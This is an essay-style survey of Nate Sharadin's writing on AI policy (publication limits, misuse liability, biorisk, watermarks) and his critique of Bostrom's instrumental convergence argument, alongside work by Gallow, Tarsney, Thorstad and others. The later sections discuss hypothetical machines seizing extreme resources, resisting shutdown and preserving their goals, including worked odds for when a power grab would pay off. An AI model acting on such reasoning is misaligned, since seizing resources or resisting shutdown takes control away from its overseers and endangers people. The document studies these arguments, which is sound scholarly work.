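By the time *Predicting and Preferring* appeared, Sharadin was also writing about AI for the general public. The 12 June newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) included his op-ed "Most AI research shouldn't be publicly released" and named no other author. According to the newsletter's summary, he grants that transparency in science is valuable but thinks complete transparency would be a mistake for AI, because AI is a dual-use technology, with both beneficial applications and harmful ones, including weapons. He proposes restricting transparency for such technologies to minimize harm.

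By itself, that reasoning supports restricting only dangerous research. To justify restricting most AI research, one also has to think that most of it is dangerous, or that nobody can tell beforehand which research will be.

The best argument for publishing comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the company first and tell the public later. Attackers learn about the flaw, but so do the people who can fix it, and attackers might have found it anyway. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether this carries over to AI. They argue that the effect of publishing depends partly on whether adequate defenses are possible and whether others would make the same discovery independently. Disclosing software flaws often favors the defenders, but they say we can't assume the same of AI research. Their framework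 gives Sharadin some support, though it favors deciding field by field rather than keeping most research secret.

People in the industry were also arguing for openness that month, but about models rather than papers. Clement Delangue, a founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told Congress that open-source models "make companies more accountable" and encourage innovation, as Axios' *AI's next battle* (2023) reported. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, later said that models anyone can download let less wealthy groups do AI research and reduce the control of a few large developers. A rule against publishing most research would sacrifice many of these benefits.

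### Misuse and liability

Sharadin's other op-ed from the summer of 2023, for the *South China Morning Post*, is about misinformation, deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Its title calls for "effective, targeted regulation" because the threat from misuse is growing. According to the summary on the newspaper's *Nate Sharadin* page, he says these threats will get worse without meaningful regulation, and complains that the proposed frameworks include no way to hold developers accountable when people misuse their systems.

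In *Large Language Models and Biorisk*, a commentary published in the *American Journal of Bioethics* that October, D'Alessandro, Lloyd and Sharadin argue that developers should be liable for damage from any reasonably foreseeable use or misuse of their models. Courts would consider what a developer had done to prevent the misuse. They also want independent experts to test biomedical AI tools before release, developers to disclose their training data in detail, and the White House to tighten information security at American biology laboratories.

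They warn that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. In one exercise, MIT students with no scientific training used chatbots for less than an hour and got the names of four possible pandemic pathogens and of DNA suppliers unlikely to check orders. In another, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals altered their drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours. Neither exercise shows that anyone could make a weapon. D'Alessandro and colleagues don't say how far the students would have gotten with a search engine, and the molecules were only predicted to be toxic. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a later review of research on these threats, found that the existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative.

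Liability would also be a particular burden for developers of open models. They can't monitor people who have downloaded a model or withdraw it from them, so a cautious company would keep its models closed and a small one might not be able to afford the risk. Sharadin may see this as an advantage. In *The Threat of Harm*, a November 2023 interview with his university's magazine, HKU Bulletin, he said that as a first step companies should stop training ever larger models and releasing them publicly. He was particularly worried about Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and retrain for harmful purposes. He also wanted developers to remove collections of dangerous molecules from the data they use to train chatbots.

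Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, favor the narrower approach of restricting certain dangerous capabilities, which may include controlling who can use certain models. This requires knowing which models have those capabilities, and Sharadin told the HKU Bulletin that this is very hard to establish. There is no standard test for whether a model could help someone synthesize smallpox, and asking the model questions can't cover everything it might be able to do. He pointed out that the lack of a test is no evidence that a model can't help. This is right, but it can't by itself justify a restriction, because it is equally true of harmless models.

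Companies have since moved some way toward his position. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released* recounts that when Anthropic released its Opus 4 model in 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. By April 2026, leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their most capable models because of biological and cybersecurity risks, according to CSET (2026), a research center at Georgetown University. But these restrictions were voluntary, whereas Sharadin had asked for regulation, and other developers continue to release powerful models for anyone to download.

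### Watermarks

Sharadin returned to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden issued an executive order that called for watermarks on AI-generated content. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognize where something came from. Sharadin (2023) argued that watermarks won't protect the public from fakes because they are easy to remove, for example by photographing an image with a phone. He compared this to a law requiring labels on homemade money. If anyone could peel off the label and the notes were otherwise perfect, nobody could trust any banknote.

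Sharadin also criticized the large developers' promised detection tools, which would determine only whether content came from their own systems. If such a tool finds no watermark, the content could still come from somebody else's model, including an open one with no watermark. In *Spot the bot* (2024), a short note in the journal *AI and Society*, he calls this a bait and switch. He would prefer widespread public education, in which developers repeatedly show people how convincing their fakes are and people learn to trust only content from known, reliable sources.

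Teal, Biecek and colleagues (2023), including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had just proposed nearly the opposite. They wanted the law to require a reliable detection method before any organization could release a general-purpose generative model to the public. This would help with the gap between developers, since everyone who released a model would need a detector. It would do less about people who download a model and modify it.

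Sharadin was wrong to write that there is "simply nowhere to locate a watermark" in text. Researchers had already found a method, which Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough* explains. The developer randomly sorts the model's vocabulary into two sets and makes the model slightly favor one of them. If the sets are equal, an ordinary 200-word passage will have about 100 words from the favored set, give or take 7, so a count of 140 is almost certainly not due to chance. According to Poleg's *AI Can See Your Watermark*, Anthropic now puts an imperceptible watermark in text from some of its Claude models in response to a European Union requirement that AI output be detectable.

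His main point still holds despite this mistake, because text without a watermark may come from another model. A detected watermark can also mislead. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* gives the example of a scientist who uses Claude to put their own findings into fluent English. Their paper then carries the same watermark as text written entirely by Claude.

### Teaching machines about value

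In the November 2023 interview, Sharadin said that he now worried less about misalignment than about misuse. By misalignment he meant things like hurtful or racist output, which recent models produced less often. Many AI safety researchers use the word for a more alarming problem, a capable system pursuing goals that people don't share. In 2024 he denied that one argument for this danger, instrumental convergence, establishes it.

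In "Morality First?", which appeared in a 2025 issue of *AI and Society*, Sharadin argues against teaching AI systems moral values before any others. He sees no good reason to start with morality, or with any other single kind of value, and thinks doing so could even be harmful, because on some philosophical views it would produce a distorted picture of value. PhilArchive has two versions of the abstract. In the one for the forthcoming paper, he attributes the distortion to "some widely accepted philosophical views about value", while in the 2025 one he says only that it follows if one particular view is true. In both, he acknowledges that developing all the kinds of value together would create new problems.

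## The argument against dangerous instrumental convergence

Sharadin wrote most of his answer to Bostrom during his fellowship and published it in *Philosophical Studies* on 21 October 2024. He argues that no existing account of promotion supports Bostrom's argument for fearing superintelligent machines.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom made the argument in a 2012 paper and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It combines two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake), so a machine could be far cleverer than any person and want only paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with different goals have reason to pursue the same means. Among these means, Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and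 more resources.

Orthogonality implies that superintelligent machines could want anything, but convergence makes their behavior partly predictable, in a worrying way. Bostrom's example is a machine with the seemingly harmless goal of calculating the decimals of pi, and no other goal. The machine could always use more computers and electricity, and people might switch it off. Bostrom says that in many situations it would have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate threats to itself. If it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating. Bostrom was fairly cautious, and wrote of seeing only the outlines of an argument for fearing that catastrophe is the default outcome. Others have used the example less cautiously. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, repeats it as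 an established premise.

Sharadin restates the argument in three steps:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
3. So a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources, almost whatever its goals are.

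The conclusion follows from the premises. Sharadin accepts the first premise, promotionalism, and grants orthogonality for the sake of argument. He also accepts that all agents could, in principle, share a reason. For example, if pressing a magic button immediately achieved one of the presser's goals, everyone would have a reason to press it. He disputes the second premise, which treats extreme resources as if they worked like that button.

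The premise is intuitive, because an agent with surplus energy can sell it and spend the money on nearly anything. But Sharadin thinks too much depends on the premise to rely on intuition. Anyone who believed the conclusion might reasonably want to ban such machines, let only governments build them, or prepare for disaster. He therefore asks whether the premise is true on the accounts of promotion that philosophers have defended.

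### Extreme, moderate or no resources

If promotion is always a comparison, as Sharadin and Dellsén had argued, the second premise is incomplete until someone names an alternative to acquiring extreme resources. Sharadin gives the example of a man called Brett, who is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This gives Brett a reason to eat people rather than poison, but not a reason to eat people whatever the alternative. It is alarming only if he is likely to face that choice.

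If the machine's alternative is to acquire no resources at all, the premise is very plausible, because an agent with nothing can do very little. But the resulting reason would lead to dangerous behavior only if the machine had to choose between extreme resources and none, whereas Bostrom claimed to describe a wide range of situations. Sharadin adds that people could prevent this choice by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. He offers this as an objection to Bostrom, not as a safety policy. He thinks that if something so simple would remove the danger, Bostrom hasn't found the danger he claimed.

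Now suppose the alternative is moderate resources. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous, assuming that people can live safely alongside machines with moderate resources but not extreme ones. But the premise is now false for many goals. Sharadin's example is his own goal of buying a stick of gum right now at the corner store, which he is as likely to achieve with $1 as with $1 million. Extreme wealth would even defeat the goal of being middle class. Bostrom cannot just add that superintelligent agents will probably have grander goals, because his argument was supposed to work without assuming anything about what they want.

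Sharadin's argument depends less on the contrastive account than his presentation suggests. Someone who rejects that account could say that the machine has a reason to acquire extreme resources, but at least as good a reason to stop at a moderate amount. The machine's behavior would be the same. In a footnote, Sharadin says that Elson's non-contrastive account also seems to undermine Bostrom's conclusion, since taking extreme resources will rarely be the best of all the things a superintelligent agent could do. Sharadin can therefore make his case without first settling a dispute about promotion, though he does need a great many goals to be like buying gum.

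### Fit and open-ended goals

Sharadin next tries the fit-based account, on which promoting a goal means making the world match it better. A world where he has $1,000,001 matches his goal of buying gum no better than one where he has $1,000,000. Similarly, Bostrom mentions a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand, and owning a continent doesn't itself mean that the machine has counted more sand. Acquiring extreme resources doesn't improve the fit unless the goal itself includes having them.

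This part of the paper is weaker because it tests a version of the account that Sharadin and Dellsén had already improved on. Sharadin anticipates that a defender of Bostrom could say resources make success more likely, and replies that this leads back to probability and its contrasts. He also says his criticisms apply equally to expected fit, the account he and Dellsén settled on. They do apply to the example of gum, which a person either buys or doesn't, but they are less convincing for the example of pi.

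Calculating pi is an open-ended goal, because there are always more decimals to calculate. Most of Bostrom's examples are of this kind, so a critic could say that the gum example is irrelevant. Sharadin replies that even if extreme resources promote every open-ended goal, Bostrom would have to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals, and he hasn't. Sharadin also denies that pursuing extreme resources generally promotes even these goals, because having resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones, and failure can be more devastating. For example, a machine that tries to take over the power grid may provoke people into switching it off.

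This distinction is real, but a machine might still do better on average by seeking extreme resources. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can safely calculate 1 trillion decimals with moderate resources. If it seeks extreme resources, it has an even chance of calculating 1,000 trillion and an even chance that people will switch it off before it calculates any. A machine that values every decimal equally will make the attempt, because the average result is 500 trillion. An account based only on the probability of achieving a goal can't explain this, since no machine will ever finish calculating pi. Expected fit can, because it counts partial success. Sharadin's best account of promotion therefore supports Bostrom's example better than the two he tests.

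### When a tiny gain counts

Even the gum example is open to objection. On the contrastive account, any increase in probability is enough for promotion. Suppose a robot with moderate resources has, say, a .999 chance of buying the gum, and extreme resources would raise this to .9991 by letting it send a second robot in case the first broke down, or pay the shop to stay open. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would then promote the goal, and the dangerous version of the premise would be true of gum. Sharadin says the two probabilities are equal. They are nearly equal for a man with a dollar in his hand, but almost any plan could fail in some way that more resources would help prevent.

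The distinction between having and pursuing is a much better answer here than it was for pi. Let p be the chance that an attempt to get extreme resources fails, and suppose failure means no gum. The attempt is worth making only if

(1 − p) × .9991 > .999

This requires p to be less than about 1 in 10,000. Few attempts to seize a large share of the world's resources would be that safe, and none would be quick enough for someone who wants gum right now.

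Sharadin could also say that the reason exists but is very weak. In this paper he considers only whether there are dangerous instrumental reasons. He argues in a companion paper, "How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?", that they are probably very weak, and may be as weak as a reason can be. He dates the companion paper 2024 but names no journal, so it may be unpublished. The claim is plausible for gum, since an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of getting it is a small gain. A machine that cared even slightly about leaving people alone would have a stronger reason not to harm them. But a weak reason can still settle a choice if nothing opposes it, and a machine that wanted only gum would have no objection to harming people.

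If tiny gains count, Sharadin can't say that the dangerous reasons usually don't exist, only that they are usually too weak or too risky to act on. That is still a serious objection to Bostrom, but it depends much more on how machines would weigh their options than on what "promote" means.

### Gallow's random desires

Examples can't easily settle whether most goals are more like gum or more like pi. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow, another of the 2023 fellows, used decision theory to investigate what an agent would do if nobody knew anything about its goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Each complete way the world could go gets a random number for how well it satisfies her desires. The average is the same for every world, and one world's number carries no information about another's. Sia does whatever has the highest expected value.

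In a one-off choice, Sia's random desires make her exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, even if one is seizing the world's resources and the other is gardening. With three or more options, she is slightly more likely to choose acts with predictable results, at least if the random values she assigns to outcomes follow a bell curve. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of many random values, so it tends to be middling. An act with one certain outcome is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations of this bias, her chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

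When Sia makes a series of choices, she also tends to preserve her desires and to keep more choices open. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. Keeping them lets her choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves her only one. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favorite, she will keep her desires two times in three.

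Gallow therefore confirms one item on Bostrom's list, preserving one's goals, but finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Even a bias toward having more choices need not favor staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. She may well play, because playing can lead to more choices. The biases also make some options more likely than others without necessarily making them likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

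Sharadin cites Gallow's work as evidence that most possible goals aren't open-ended. The evidence is indirect, because Gallow's results are about which acts random desires favor, not about how many goals are open-ended. A reader also raised a strong objection to them when Gallow posted a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?* online. The equal odds Gallow finds apply to complete plans, but Bostrom's claim is about what machines would do early on. Random desires are as likely to favor a plan to make a million small changes to the world as a plan to spend one turn improving technology and the rest making changes ten times as large. But nearly all the best plans, for nearly all desires, could still begin by improving technology.

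Gallow had answered an earlier version of this objection by describing two opposing biases. Sia is more likely to seek power because more plans involve it, but less likely because those plans have less predictable results. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. Other readers doubted that how much an agent values one world is unrelated to how much it values a similar one, since an agent that likes a world with a billion paperclips will presumably also like one with a billion and one. One of them thought the only non-arbitrary way to count goals is to look at which ones real training methods produce. This is as much a problem for Bostrom as for Gallow, since Bostrom also reasons from ignorance about what machines will want.

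### Later defenses and criticisms

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. Tarsney also uses random goals, but asks about power, roughly the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Suppose an agent in position A can do everything it could do in position B, and can also shift the odds at least slightly toward whatever outcome it prefers. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer A to B, and will run some risk to get there. How much risk it will accept depends on how much it stands to gain, as in the calculation about gum.

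Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power may confer this sort of advantage, though only with a good deal of idealization. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which position gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while one that is hard to please wants better odds of the few good ones. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict relatively little about machines in a world like today's, where nobody can get complete control and trying is dangerous, but much more about machines with a good chance of near-absolute power.

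This is a problem for Sharadin's distinction between having resources and pursuing them, because pursuing them becomes less risky as a machine becomes more capable. Gallow replies to a similar point that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that costs will be low for a superintelligent machine is assuming something about its desires. That is right about costs such as time and effort, but a machine's chance of failing doesn't depend on whether it minds failing. Sharadin's distinction is therefore least reassuring about the highly capable machines that worried Bostrom.

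Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is on Sharadin's side but doesn't cite him. Thorstad points out that power could be useful for many goals even if not many agents pursue it, and that many agents could pursue it without going so far as to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An argument that AI would cause a catastrophe has to show that machines would go to such extremes.

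Much of Thorstad's paper is about a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their mathematical model, most ways of assigning rewards to states favor actions that keep more options open. Since a machine that has shut down has no options, the theorem seems to show that most machines would resist shutdown. Thorstad responds by adding Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that machines will tend to go there and stay. Anyone who objects that an intelligent machine would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike concedes that counting states is a poor way to predict what intelligent machines will do, and the argument about shutdown relies on counting states.

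Thorstad's evidence that machines won't have terrible goals is less impressive. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. But a model can give the right answer to a question like this and still behave badly when it has a long task and the means to do harm.

Sharadin's colleagues Cappelen and Goldstein, writing with John Hawthorne, take the opposite view. They had argued that instrumental convergence is one reason to doubt that powerful AI would spare humanity, since a machine that seized control of the Earth could better achieve its goals, whatever they were. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the thesis doesn't specify how much power machines would pursue or what they would give up for it. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Svarc says that showing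 humanity is in danger would require showing that, for many plausible goals, seeking power is a machine's best option even if this destroys humanity. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still count convergence among their main challenges to optimism about alignment.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), which Rhyss wrote with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, rejects even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had confirmed. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the necessary means to any goal it has. One objection is that the agent still has the goal when it decides to abandon it. If a machine that wants paperclips foresees that it will stop making them after the change, it seems to be choosing badly by its own standards. Gallow's Sia judges such a change by the desires she has when she decides.

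Nobody seems to have answered Sharadin's dilemma in detail. Tarsney thanks him for comments and cites his paper in a footnote as skeptical of such arguments, but doesn't discuss it.

### Particular dangerous goals

Sharadin agrees that machines with certain goals could be very dangerous. If a machine can best achieve its goal by taking resources that people need, it has an instrumental reason to take them. He rejects only the claim that almost any goal would have this result. The danger therefore depends on which goals machines have, and Gallow concludes that finding this out will take careful empirical work. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they may not choose modest ones. A company that trains an AI system to make as much money as possible gives it a goal much more like calculating pi than like buying gum.
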